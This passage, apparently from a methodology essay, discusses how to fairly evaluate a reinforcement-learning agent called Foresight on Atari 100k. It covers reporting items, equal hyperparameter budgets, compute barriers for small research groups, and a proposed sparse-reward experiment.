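- the number of test episodes, the rate of random actions, the rule for lost lives, whether the games use sticky actions, and the library versions;
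- the discount factor in training and in scoring, which Castro points out are usually different;
- the difference in IQM between Foresight and each control, with its interval;
- the number of updates, the GPU-hours and the type of graphics card, next to the 100,000 interactions.

The last item matters because Foresight makes about 197,000 updates, twice as many as DER, and the extra updates are a bigger drawback for readers with a slow computer than for those with a slow simulator.

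Tanaka and Mahmood recommend adding the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the runs. Ten runs are too few to estimate those percentiles well, so Foresight's designers would do better to plot all ten.

### Do equal budgets punish complex methods?

Foresight has one more hyperparameter to tune than Matched DER, so 20 trials cover its search space less thoroughly. Suppose that 10% of Matched DER's configurations work well, and that Foresight also needs a loss weight from one particular third of its range. Twenty trials then have an 88% chance of including a good configuration for Matched DER, but only a 49% chance for Foresight.

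One reason to keep the budget equal is that anyone who adopts Foresight will face the same search. Patterson and colleagues recommend trying at least the same number of settings for every method. They also suggest that designers can handicap their own method, for example with a smaller network, so that any remaining gain is a lower bound. However, they accept tests with near-optimal settings when a method's new hyperparameters are not yet well understood and someone could plausibly find a rule for setting them automatically. The designers' experience with the loss weight probably makes up for much of the penalty, because they can search a narrow range. If they still think 20 trials are too few, they can add a larger search for Foresight and report it separately alongside the equal one.

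If Foresight takes longer to train than Matched DER, the designers must also choose whether to give each method the same number of trials or the same number of GPU-hours. Equal trials suit a claim about learning from little data, while equal GPU-hours suit a claim about which agent to choose on a fixed computing budget.

### Small groups and the purpose of benchmarks

Atari 100k takes little compute compared with the standard Atari schedule. Aitchison and colleagues estimate that one run of Rainbow on all 57 games takes 13,680 GPU-hours, three times as many as the whole two-agent plan for Foresight. When they wrote, only one of the 17 algorithms with full results on a popular leaderboard came from outside Google and DeepMind. Mathieu and colleagues surveyed 18 papers at a major 2022 conference that tested agents on simulated robots, and 11 used only three to five runs.

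Stricter standards could exclude small groups altogether. Patterson and colleagues argue that researchers should choose questions that fit their computers, and that a flawed experiment isn't worth running just because a group has enough compute for it. They also think that not every paper about a new algorithm needs leaderboard results. This advice helps small groups only if reviewers agree with it, and Patterson and colleagues complain that the field uses benchmark gains to decide which ideas are taken seriously.

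Castro argues that well-designed experiments on small environments can give insights that carry over to Atari. One candidate is MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. It would suit a question about extra updates but not one about Foresight's loss, because it gives the agent a list of objects on a grid instead of raw images.

Castro and Patterson et al. want experiments to explain why a method works. Foresight's designers might believe that the prediction loss helps most when rewards are rare, because the network then has little else to learn from. They could test this by changing one game so that it saves up rewards and gives them out every 1, 10, 50 or 200 interactions. Running Foresight and Matched DER 15 times each on every version would take 480 GPU-hours, less than a quarter of the compute for the final test on 26 games. If Foresight's lead grew steadily as rewards became rarer, other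 researchers would know when to try the loss, which they couldn't learn from a higher IQM.

An experiment on one modified game can also make a method look better than it is, because the experiment's designers choose the game. It wouldn't show whether the loss hurts performance in games with frequent rewards, as exploration bonuses did on some Atari games. The designers could run both this experiment and the two-month version of the benchmark test in 1,920 hours, less than half the time needed for the full two-agent plan.
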